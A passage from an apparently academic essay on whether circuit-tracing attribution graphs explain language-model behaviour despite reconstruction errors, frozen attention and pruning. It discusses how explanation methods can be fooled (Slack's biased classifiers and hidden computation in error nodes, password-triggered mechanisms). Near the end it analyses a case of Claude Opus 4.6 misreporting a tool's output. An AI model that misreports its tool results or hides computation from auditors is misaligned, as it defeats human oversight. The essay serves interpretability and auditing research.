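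Doyle and colleagues also discuss sentences such as "The house burned down because of faulty wiring, but the wiring wasn't faulty," which sound incoherent and so suggest that explanations need true causes. They reply that this requirement may apply only to everyday explanations, since idealizations are common in science. But their own example concerns a general law, whereas circuit tracing usually explains a single event. "The model output 'Austin' because of a Texas step, but there was no Texas step" sounds just as incoherent as the wiring sentence. Their argument can therefore justify false assumptions in how researchers calculate a graph, but it gives little support to a graph that includes a false cause.

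### Does the graph reveal a pattern or impose one?

Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* (2026) that idealizations contribute to understanding by being false. Many factors influence any event, and a false assumption lets people ignore some of them so that a pattern stands out. For instance, game theorists explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Real inheritance is more complicated, and the assumption conveys that the complications don't disturb the pattern. She holds that such an assumption may be plainly false, but that the representation built on it should be approximately true.

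The paper's main aim is to shift the burden of proof. Philosophers usually treat the truth requirement as the default and ask whether idealizations force them to give it up. Potochnik thinks that its defenders should have to show why it is important to play down what false assumptions contribute. She doesn't claim to have refuted them, and she says that some accuracy requirement is undoubtedly necessary. Her argument is that a focus on truth leaves three habits of scientists unexplained:

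- They keep using idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available.
- They give several different explanations of the same thing.
- They shape explanations around their own interests. When western bluebirds displace mountain bluebirds after a wildfire, one biologist may ask about access to resources and another about aggression, and each simplifies different things.

Circuit tracers share the first and third habits when they simplify a graph. They use a pruned graph although they have the full one, and they group features by what matters for their question. Reconstruction errors are different because researchers train larger CLTs to get rid of them, whereas physicists do not want to add interactions between the particles of an ideal gas. So the fact that nearly every graph contains errors is not evidence that the errors help anyone understand.

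The second habit raises a problem about the two graphs for "sell" in the MIT licence. Elgin mentions that physicists model an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for some problems and as a rigid shell for others, although the two models contradict each other. The per-layer graph and the CLT graph are a different case, because both are supposed to show whether the model uses general grammar or only memory on the same prompt. A researcher can't use both answers, and calling them two perspectives doesn't settle which one is right.

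It matters a lot whether an idealization reveals an existing pattern or creates one. The drop model reveals a pattern that real drops have. A transcoder can also create a pattern, because its training penalizes active features and so tends to produce a sparse account whether or not the original model's computation is sparse. In Lange and colleagues' toy network, the CLT's lookup table came entirely from this penalty. We probably also learn little about the original model from the many features that didn't reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder a second time.

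The evidence is better for the rhyme. Results from two quite different surrogates suggested a plan for "rabbit" at the line break, and changing the internal state there changed the rhyme. The Dallas swap likewise suggests that the original model has a step for Texas, though the shape of that step in the graph may still depend partly on the CLT.

Potochnik argues against the view that an idealized explanation is strictly true of the pattern, even if it isn't strictly true of the phenomenon. An ideal gas does consist of non-interacting particles, she replies, but no real gas does, and people wanted to explain the real gas. Similarly, an attribution graph before pruning is exactly true of the local replacement model, but the question was about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

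### Is it enough to predict and steer?

*Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) treats understanding as a skill rather than a kind of knowledge. People understand a phenomenon if they can use a theory to predict how the system will behave. The theory doesn't have to be true, but it has to be intelligible, meaning it has qualities that scientists value because those qualities make models easier to build. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, de Regt says that a theory is intelligible to scientists who have the skills to use it fruitfully. The same graph can therefore be intelligible to someone who has examined hundreds of features but useless to a newcomer.

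The Dallas graph does well by this standard, since Lindsey and colleagues used it to predict what a swap would do. Graphs in general predict fairly well which features affect which others, but not how large the effects are several layers later. Someone who works with these graphs therefore has some understanding of the original model's coarse responses and much less of its finer ones. De Regt's account easily accommodates this difference, because skills come in degrees.

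Being able to steer the model is a weaker achievement. Suppose someone tries thousands of random vectors on the Dallas prompt until one turns "Austin" into "Sacramento". This person can change the answer but has no idea what to try on a prompt about Oakland. De Regt would not call this understanding, because the person is not using a theory. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, using a theory means exercising the judgement and skills needed to construct explanatory models with it.

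The toy CLT is a harder case for de Regt. Its lookup table is easy to use and predicts the network's output on all 16 inputs. A person who has grasped the table understands the network if only outputs count, but not if interventions count as well, because the table doesn't show that cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer. "Behaviour" can cover both, so a defender of de Regt can choose the wider reading, which is the right one for the demanding kind of understanding that Skow describes. On that reading, prediction is a fairly strict test, and a graph that passes it over a wide range of interventions probably gets a good deal right about the original's steps.

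### Could a fluent false story pass?

The main objection to all these accounts is that, without a truth condition, grasping a coherent but made-up explanation would count as understanding. Researchers who trace circuits have practical reasons to worry about this, because people can usually find a plausible label for a feature, and tidy diagrams are persuasive.

Gordon adapts an example from Wayne Riggs. You can't understand why your friend is terrified of water, so you make up a story in which his parents once punished him harshly near a lake. You know how the parts of the story fit together and what would follow from it, but you don't understand his fear. Gordon argues that this is because you haven't committed yourself to the story, and that you might come to understand his fear if you found evidence that the story was true.

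A variation on the case counts against this diagnosis. Suppose you find good but misleading evidence for the punishment, when the real cause of your friend's fear was a boating accident. You now endorse a coherent story on good evidence, but you still don't understand why your friend is afraid. A lack of coherence, commitment or responsible use of evidence therefore can't explain why you don't understand.

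Elgin anticipates a simpler form of the objection. She writes that a well-crafted conspiracy theory isn't acceptable just because its claims support each other. A commitment is acceptable only if responsible inquirers would endorse it on reflection, under standards they set for one another. This excludes the story you made up, since nobody had any reason to endorse it, but it doesn't clearly exclude the story with misleading evidence. To exclude that story, Elgin needs her other requirement, that an account be grounded in fact. She calls the connection to fact a tether, and exemplification is one kind. The punishment story has no tether for its central event, because nothing in your friend's past corresponds to it. A graph whose central step has no counterpart in the original model fails for the same reason.

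Elgin's tether requirement applies to the whole account and lets individual claims be false, so it differs from a truth requirement, though factivists may suspect the two are the same. She could count frozen attention as part of a researcher's understanding, whereas Lawler would count it only as a means of extracting truths. Still, the two sides would reject nearly the same graphs as accounts of what caused a single answer.

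Gordon brings the factive view closer to non-factive accounts by giving a rule for telling central beliefs from peripheral ones, which Kvanvig's account lacked. A belief is central if being wrong about it would seriously damage a person's ability to make predictions and work with information about the subject. For example, someone who dates the start of Socialist realism to 1931 instead of 1932 can still reason well about Russian history, but someone who wrongly believes that a relative committed several murders will be wrong about him in many other ways.

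By this rule, the claim that Texas contributes is central to the Dallas explanation, and the exact edge weights mostly aren't. The memorized link that may supply 4 of the 10 points for "Austin" could count as either central or peripheral. Someone who doesn't know about the link can still predict the result of a full swap to California, but may wrongly expect "Austin" to disappear when the "Texas" features are switched off. Gordon suggests judging centrality over a suitably wide range of predictions, which would make the link central. Doyle and colleagues complain that defenders of factivity can dismiss any inconvenient falsehood as peripheral, but Gordon's rule at least makes that harder.

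De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, replace truth with effectiveness as a requirement for understanding. Gurova (2021), in *The Uses of Truth*, reports that by effectiveness they mean a tendency to produce correct predictions, successful applications and fruitful ideas for research. De Regt and Gijsbers count the phlogiston theory as effective, unlike astrology or the theory that angels push the planets. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but the theory explained many observations and inspired experiments that led to the isolation of hydrogen and oxygen.

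Most fluent but false explanations of a network would fail this test because they would predict the wrong effects. But how effective a graph appears depends on which tests people run and on the range and strength of the interventions they choose. An untested graph has no record of success, however convincing its labels are.

Non-factivists therefore have grounds for rejecting many graphs. The graph for the garbled request about password-stealing software can't exemplify how the words led to the refusal, because error nodes hide that step, and nobody could use it to predict which other spellings would avoid a refusal. The toy CLT's lookup table imposes a pattern of its own and fails when someone intervenes between the layers. The graph for "Aunt Sally" may be good enough for showing where "Sally" came from, but not for explaining why the model attended there.

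*True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), a review in the journal *Mind*, raises a different objection, that Elgin's view makes many simple comparisons of understanding impossible. Circuit tracers often need such comparisons, for instance to decide between two CLTs. De Regt could compare the predictions each CLT lets people make, but Elgin would have to weigh two whole networks of commitments against each other, and it is hard to see how to do that precisely.

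### Factivity in the philosophy of machine learning

According to Oh and Jin, Páez treats understanding-why in machine learning as a local form of objectual understanding, and doubts whether even understanding-why is factive once idealizations are involved. This would relax the truth requirement for the kind of understanding where most philosophers think it is strongest. But the standard example supporting that requirement, a fire wrongly blamed on an arsonist, involves a wrong cause rather than an idealization. Páez's doubt is therefore a better defence of a graph with frozen attention than of one with an invented step.

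Beisbart and Räz describe objectual understanding as knowledge of a domain together with a grasp of how things in it are connected. The connections may be merely logical or probabilistic, and a person can have some of this understanding without any explanation. Someone who has studied many graphs might in this sense understand how Claude 3.5 Haiku deals with geography, even if none of the graphs fully explains an answer. On a strict reading of Räz and Beisbart, explanatory understanding requires a how-actually explanation, which identifies the real mechanism, while a how-possibly explanation gives something weaker. An untested Dallas graph is at best a how-possibly explanation. The swap brings one of its claims, that the state contributes, close to a how-actually claim.

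Oh and Jin's own argument concerns scientists who train a network on a phenomenon, explain the network, and then draw conclusions about the phenomenon. They argue that the network may work differently from the phenomenon even if it predicts every outcome correctly and the explanation describes it perfectly. Making the network more reliable or the explanation more faithful therefore doesn't show that the network works the way the phenomenon does. They add that this also holds for circuit-level explanations, from which scientists learn more about the network but not about the world.

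The same gap appears within circuit tracing. Here the original model is the phenomenon, the replacement model is the network that imitates it, and the attribution graph is the explanation. The full graph describes the local replacement model exactly, and the replacement model reproduces the original's outputs more or less well, but neither fact shows that the two models work the same way. The parallel is imperfect because matching the original at every layer gives some evidence of shared structure. The toy CLT shows, however, that this evidence can be misleading.

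Oh and Jin think that only outside evidence can close the gap. This evidence could come from independent theory, similar systems whose structure is known, or interventions on the phenomenon. Without it, they say, a faithful description of a reliable model describes only an instrument. They would want such evidence even for the modest claim that an explanation shows how something might work. In circuit tracing, interventions on the original model can supply it.

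## Which distortions are harmless, and can this be tested?

Even when an intervention confirms one claim from an attribution graph, the rest of the graph still describes a replacement model that differs from the original. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this way of explaining black boxes, systems whose workings people can't follow. Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that Rudin thinks people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them "must be wrong". Sullivan thinks some of these explanations could succeed despite their falsehoods, as the ideal gas law does, and proposes ways to test which ones do.

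### Must a second model be wrong?

Rudin's argument is a dilemma. If a readable model gave the same output as the black box on every input, people could use it instead of the black box. If the two models sometimes differ, the readable one is wrong about what the black box does on those inputs. For example, if it agrees with a bank's black box on 90 percent of loan applications, then for the other 10 percent it explains a decision that the bank's model didn't make.

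Researchers who use circuit tracing face a version of this dilemma, because so far they have to choose between a readable replacement model and one that matches the original exactly. Without the error terms, the replacement model's MLP computation consists entirely of features, which people can try to read, but its output often differs from the original's. Adding the error terms makes the output always match, but part of it then comes from constants that nobody can interpret.

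The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to objections of this kind in 2022. His main example is LIME. Roughly, LIME explains why a black box rejected a loan application by making many copies of the application with slightly different income, debt and so on. It runs the black box on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the decisions, counting the copies closest to the real application most. If debt has the largest weight in the sum, LIME gives debt as the main reason for the rejection.

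Fleisher grants that a weighted sum is a different calculation from the black box's and that the two sometimes disagree, but he thinks neither fact keeps people from understanding the decision. The derivation of the ideal gas law also describes particles that don't behave like real ones, and its predictions are slightly off, but students who learn it understand gases better. LIME has three benefits that he also finds in idealized scientific models. It is simple enough to grasp, it marks minor factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and it picks out the pattern that interests a loan applicant, such as which small changes would get the loan approved. He concedes that a bad model can be simple too, so these benefits count in a model's favour only if it also predicts well.

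LIME has had successes that support him. Its inventors used it on an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, and found that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background. LIME's weighted sum exposed this problem even though it worked nothing like the classifier.

Only half of this reply applies to circuit tracing. LIME's users want to know which inputs mattered, and two different algorithms can depend on the same inputs. An attribution graph is also meant to show the steps between input and output, and a different algorithm may have different steps. So a replacement model can be somewhat inexact and still explain an answer, but it can't differ from the original in the steps the graph is supposed to reveal.

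Fleisher's defence is also a defence in principle. He acknowledges that LIME often disagrees with SHAP, a similar method that divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows at most that these methods aim at a useful kind of idealization. Experiments are needed to find out whether they achieve it.

### Are a transcoder's errors idealizations?

Fleisher's reply compares the faults of an explanation to idealizations in physics, so it matters whether a transcoder's errors are idealizations. They don't seem to be on Weisberg's definition, because nobody introduced them on purpose. We also can't say in advance why they should be harmless, whereas a physicist can when she ignores the forces between particles in a thin gas.

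The philosopher of science John Norton draws the line elsewhere. For him, an approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the real one. One of his examples is an object falling through air. If air resistance grows in proportion to speed, the object's speed after t seconds is

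v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. For a short fall, v is close to gt. With g = 10 and k = 0.1, the true speed after one second is about 9.5 metres per second, and gt gives 10.

Saying that an object falling through air has a speed of about gt during the first second is an approximation. An idealization introduces a different, imaginary object that falls through a vacuum, so its speed is exactly gt. But this imaginary object also keeps accelerating forever. After 30 seconds it falls at about 300 metres per second, while the real one falls at about 95 and will never exceed 100.

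In these terms, "the features reproduce this MLP output with a small error" is an approximation. The replacement model is an idealization because it is a second system that runs by itself. For Norton, it doesn't matter whether its differences from the original are intended. As with the object in the vacuum, the risk is that people ascribe the replacement model's other properties, including its shortcuts between layers, to the original. A small reconstruction error is no evidence that the original shares them. Circuit tracers can't avoid this risk by using only approximations, because the edges of an attribution graph are properties of the replacement model.

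Weisberg also sorts idealizations by how scientists use and justify them. In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem because they can't yet solve the full version, and they expect to put the complications back later. In minimalist idealization, they include only the factors that matter most and don't intend to add the rest. In multiple-models idealization, they use several incompatible models. For example, chemists use two theories of chemical bonds that make conflicting assumptions.

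Frozen attention is fairly close to the Galilean type, since some researchers are already working on graphs that also explain attention. Pruning is closer to the minimalist type. Reconstruction errors don't fit any type well. Researchers hope to get rid of them, as with Galilean idealizations, but they don't make anything simpler.

### Does it matter that nobody chose the errors?

A distortion can do harm even when it is deliberate and precisely known. Sullivan's example is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built to measure how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted too much of the blame from highways to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

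Freezing attention is also a deliberate distortion, and it may not be harmless. But researchers know exactly what they have frozen, so they can easily test its effect by repeating an intervention with attention free to change. Suppose replacing Texas with California shifts the balance between "Austin" and "Sacramento" by 6 points with attention frozen and by 5.5 points with it free to change. Freezing then hardly matters for this prompt. If the answer changes to "Sacramento" only when attention is frozen, the graph has left out something important.

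Boyle's law suggests that unchosen errors can also be harmless. Robert Boyle published the law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, in the 1660s, decades before anyone could derive it from the motion of particles. He couldn't have explained why the forces between particles make so little difference. People could rely on the law because it kept agreeing with measurements, and later measurements showed where it fails.

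A closer comparison is fitting a straight line to a set of points in statistics. Researchers choose to use a line, but they don't choose how far each point lies from it. To find out whether these leftover distances are harmless, they check them for patterns. For example, a line might relate people's height to their weight. If the points for men lie mostly above the line and the points for women mostly below it, the line leaves out a difference between the sexes. If there is no such pattern, the line is good enough for comparing men and women, even though no point lies exactly on it.

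Researchers could check a transcoder's errors in a similar way. For the Dallas prompt, they could collect error vectors from prompts about many Texan and Californian cities and train a simple classifier to predict the state from the errors alone. If it does no better than chance, the errors probably contain little that could decide between "Austin" and "Sacramento", although a more complex classifier might still find something. If it succeeds, the errors contain information about the state, and researchers could test whether the original model uses it by adding the difference between the Oakland errors and the Dallas errors to the original's MLP outputs on the Dallas prompt. If the model still answers "Austin" by about the same margin, the errors are harmless for this question.

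This seems to be the best defence of learned errors. Nobody has to know beforehand why an error is harmless if experiments can show afterwards that it is. But the experiments have to cover the cases people care about. That is easier for a gas, where pressure and temperature are most of what can vary, than for texts, which can differ in countless ways. The Dallas test, for example, would not show whether the same errors matter for a question about Texan history.

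Sullivan allows that explanations of AI systems may need types of idealization unknown in the natural sciences. For example, many of these explanations concern a single decision, while scientific idealizations usually ignore particulars to reach something general. But she warns against treating the declaration of a new type as proof of success. Anyone who calls a transcoder's errors idealizations still has to show that the errors are harmless.

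### Three rules for a successful idealization

To test whether an explanation succeeds, Sullivan first asks what purpose it serves and which type of idealization suits that purpose. She then looks for a rule that experiments can check, and finally asks whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. She provisionally treats explanations of AI systems as minimalist idealizations in Strevens's sense, which may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She considers three rules for checking whether an explanation meets this condition, where b is the black box and e is the model that explains it.

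- **Map** requires the same output from both models on every input: e(x) = b(x) for all x.
- **Elimination** requires that whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant really be irrelevant. If X is the full set of input features and I_e the set that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of I_e.
- **Prob** relaxes either of the other rules. It requires only that the rule hold with a probability above some threshold t.

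Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income, debt, age and postcode, and the explanation for a rejection mentions only debt. Checking elimination means removing income, age and postcode from the application, one at a time and in every combination. The model has to reject the application in all seven tests.

Sullivan finds drawbacks in each rule. Map ignores the reasons for a decision, so a model could pass it and still give the wrong reasons. Elimination checks the reasons, but people have to repeat the check for every decision. Prob suits an engineer looking for common faults, but a rejected applicant wants to know the actual reason, not the most likely one.

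LIME and SHAP fail the map test. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method reached only close to 85 percent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. She doubts that 80 percent agreement would be enough to show what caused a decision. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination, but an attack by Slack and colleagues suggests that LIME and SHAP would fail that test too. They built biased classifiers that detected the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP rely on and gave unbiased outputs for them, so the explanations hid the feature that mattered most for real people. Sullivan concludes that a method may have to pass both tests.

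### The rules applied to circuit tracing

Sullivan doesn't discuss circuit tracing. Her rules are about the inputs and outputs of a black box, so applying them to features and error nodes extends her framework in ways she might not entirely accept.

The replacement model clearly fails map, since it agrees with the original on only 50 percent of the test prompts. Whether it passes prob depends on which prompts are counted. Prob makes little sense for a single prompt, where the probability that two fixed models agree is either 1 or 0. It has to mean the share of prompts on which they agree, which was far higher for Mao and colleagues' templates. A claim that a replacement model passes prob is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the prompts and the threshold.

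In a narrow domain, researchers could check map completely. Ameisen and colleagues charted when each feature is active on 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Running the replacement model on all 10,000 and comparing its answers with the original's would show whether it passes map for this kind of addition. A pass would establish a domain where map holds, much as a gas law holds within a range of pressures, but that domain would not include three-digit numbers or sums written in words.

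The local replacement model passes map on its own prompt by construction, so passing is no evidence for the graph.

Elimination is more informative. In Sullivan's own version, researchers would remove input words that have little influence in the graph. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on "DAG", so the original model should still produce "DAG" without it. It might well not, because Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" works by changing where the model attends. A failure would expose a harmful effect of frozen attention, and the test takes only one run of the original model. However, removing "National" also leaves the "(N" at the end of the prompt without a matching word, which could itself change the output, so it would help to also try replacing "National" with other words that begin with N.

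Researchers can also apply elimination inside the network, to the error nodes and pruned nodes. To remove an error node, they replace the true MLP output, y, with the features' output, ŷ, before passing it to the next part of the original model. Doing this at every layer and position recreates the replacement model, except that attention and normalization may or may not stay frozen. In this one case, then, elimination tests the same thing as map, and about half of the test prompts would already fail.

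The rest would still have to pass for every smaller group of error nodes, because errors can cancel each other out. Suppose "Austin" leads its closest rival by 2 points, and one error node adds 3 points to the lead while another takes away 3. Removing both nodes leaves the lead at 2, but removing only the helpful one lowers it to −1, and the rival wins. The features then give the right answer only because two large gaps in the explanation happen to cancel out. Researchers could test only a sample of the groups, because a prompt of 10 tokens in the small research model has 170 error nodes, one for each of the 17 MLP layers at each token, and so about 1.5 × 10^51 possible groups.

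The result also depends on what researchers put in place of the removed part. Suppose an error node contributes 1.5 points to "Austin" on the Dallas prompt and between 1.4 and 1.6 on every similar prompt. If researchers set the node to zero, the lead of "Austin" shrinks by 1.5 and the answer may change, but if they set it to its average over those prompts, the lead barely changes. The node helps the model produce "Austin", but it doesn't favour "Austin" for Dallas in particular. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on what researchers want to explain.

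Elimination can miss gaps in a graph when the network has backup routes. If either of two routes is enough to produce "Austin", a graph that shows only one of them passes, whichever one it is. Ameisen and colleagues make the related point that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output doesn't strictly need it, especially where several mechanisms work in parallel, which they often see.

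The scores for pruned graphs don't show whether elimination holds. Researchers calculate a completeness score of 0.70 from the graph's edges, without running the original model with the missing nodes removed. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately gave no such score for the much smaller diagrams that readers usually see. These diagrams omit uninteresting but necessary features, such as "this is a math problem". Removing those features from the model would probably make its answer wrong, so a diagram could fail elimination for a reason that few readers care about.

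Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could compare families of prompts and ignore the features that all of them share. One of their examples shows how this could make a test fairer. The small research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 percent confidence. One path in the graph runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other runs from the name to features for basketball. The general sports path doesn't help explain why the model chose basketball over other sports, since it would be there for any athlete.

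Researchers could keep the path from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" unchanged and set everything else, including the error nodes, to its values on the same prompt about a tennis player. The general sports features would hardly change. If the model still answered "basketball", the diagram could leave out the rest without misleading anyone about why the model picked that sport. If it answered "tennis", information about the athlete must have passed through parts the diagram omits.

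### Harmless for what purpose?

Sullivan uses loan decisions to show that an explanation can serve one purpose and fail another. Some explanations identify the smallest feasible change that would reverse a rejection, such as paying off part of a debt. This can be good advice even if the applicant's gender weighed more heavily in the decision. Nobody can act on advice to change their gender, so the explanation has to leave out the factor that mattered most. The explanation helps the applicant get a loan but would badly mislead a regulator looking for discrimination.

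Circuit tracers also use graphs for different purposes, and the same departure from the original can be harmless for one and serious for another:

| Departure | Forming a hypothesis | Explaining one answer | Ruling out a hidden mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error nodes | Mostly harmless, unless they cover most of the prompt | Harmless if the answer survives when researchers remove or swap them | Harmful until someone finds out what they contain |
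| Frozen attention | Harmless if the graph still suggests something to test | Harmless if interventions have the same effect with attention free | Harmful, since a mechanism could work by redirecting attention |
| Pruned nodes | Harmless | Harmless if the graph passes elimination for the question at hand | Harmful, but researchers can go back to the full graph |
| Missing inactive features | Harmless if comparisons between prompts reveal the important ones | Harmful if the answer depends on something staying silent | Harmful, since the prompt may lack whatever triggers the mechanism |
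| Wrong labels | Costs a failed experiment | Harmful at a central step | Harmful, since a dangerous feature may have an innocent label |

The standard can be low for a hypothesis because the experiment that follows will catch many mistakes. An explanation of one answer has to get that answer's main causes right. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism needs much more, because the mechanism could be in anything the graph leaves out. If features that look harmless account for 80 percent of an output, that may be enough for a researcher who wants to know where the answer came from, but the auditor's main concern is the other 20 percent.

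An auditor can sometimes limit how much the unexplained part could have affected the answer. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, and "refuse" leads "comply" by 5 points. If the error nodes together contribute at most 2 points in either direction, they can't have determined the answer. The 2-point limit has to include the indirect effects of errors on later features, which may switch on or off when an error changes. It also applies to only one prompt. A mechanism that responds to a rare password contributes nothing on ordinary prompts, so even an error-free graph of an ordinary prompt would not reveal it.

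Slack and colleagues' attack is another reason for caution, since a system's makers may want to hide something from the explanation. If developers trained a model to keep certain features inactive, it might learn to do the same computation in a form that the transcoder fails to capture, which would leave it in the error nodes. A model with harmful errors could then have the same reconstruction score as one whose errors happen to be harmless.

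*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes requiring stronger evidence when acting on a wrong explanation would do more harm. For exploratory work, it may be enough to report how often a method produces fabricated claims and to separate checked claims from unchecked ones. In an audit, a claim about what an internal state does should be recorded only after it passes an intervention test. Šekrst and Geld also point out that researchers can usually check explanations of ordinary behaviour in some other way, but for strategic deception or hidden goals in a commercial model, nobody knows the right answer to check them against.

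### The case of the ignored tool result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, includes an audit of this kind. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported the output of its tools. In one case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

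The researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user. They then computed an attribution graph, which showed two competing mechanisms. Attention to the tool's output activated an "ends in 92" feature and promoted the wrong answer. But the model had already worked out the correct answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and attention to that earlier computation promoted an answer ending in 91. The second mechanism was stronger, and Anthropic concluded that 491 came from the earlier computation, not from an intention to deceive.

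The features related to deception did become active after the model had given its answer. If they weren't active earlier, they can't have caused the answer. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe internal states in words. At the token after "491", one of its descriptions was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When they had the model write the user's next message, it wrote questions doubting that the output was really 491. Anthropic therefore thinks that the model inserted the number for a harmless reason and then registered that its report was misleading.

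The graph was a very good source of hypotheses. The first look at the features had suggested deception, and the graph provided a specific alternative that researchers can test. Šekrst and Geld report some support for this alternative from a natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions of the model's internal states also indicated that the model was using an answer it had stored earlier. The agreement is some evidence for the alternative, because the two methods simplify the network in different ways.

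The graph also explains much of why the model wrote 491 instead of 492, but how much depends on the contribution of the error nodes, the unexplained part. Suppose 491 led 492 by 3 points. If error nodes contributed half a point of that lead, the two mechanisms in the graph account for the outcome. If they contributed 4 points, the two mechanisms alone would have produced 492, and the graph would have missed the deciding factor. Anthropic gives no such figure in its account of the case and reports no intervention. The error rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku can't supply the figure, because these graphs used a different kind of substitute, called a weakly causal crosscoder. It is at least reassuring that the account covers what the model attended to, because a graph that took attention as given would have missed the main point here.

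The conclusion that the model had no intention to deceive needs the strongest evidence, and the graph is not enough to establish it. A person who deliberately misreports a thermometer also has to get the false number from somewhere, and might well use the one they expected to see. Tracing 491 to an earlier computation therefore doesn't explain why the model passed it off as the tool's result. The account identifies which mechanism was stronger but not what made it stronger. The same two mechanisms could appear in the graph if some further process had turned the model's attention away from surprising results in order to hide them.

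Nothing in the case suggests such a process, and the harmless explanation is probably right. Researchers could test this explanation by inhibiting the "ends in 91" feature where the model reads the question, which should make the model report 492. They could also give the model a problem too hard to solve in advance and have the tool return an absurd result, such as a negative number of apples. The model should report that result, because it would have no stored answer to substitute. A model that tends to hide surprising results might still misreport it.

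Sullivan's last step is to ask whether people understand the limits of the explanation they receive, so it also matters who reads a system card. The published diagram shows two competing mechanisms and no unexplained remainder. A specialist knows that such diagrams leave things out, but a policymaker could easily take the two mechanisms for the whole computation and conclude that the researchers had looked everywhere for deception and found none.
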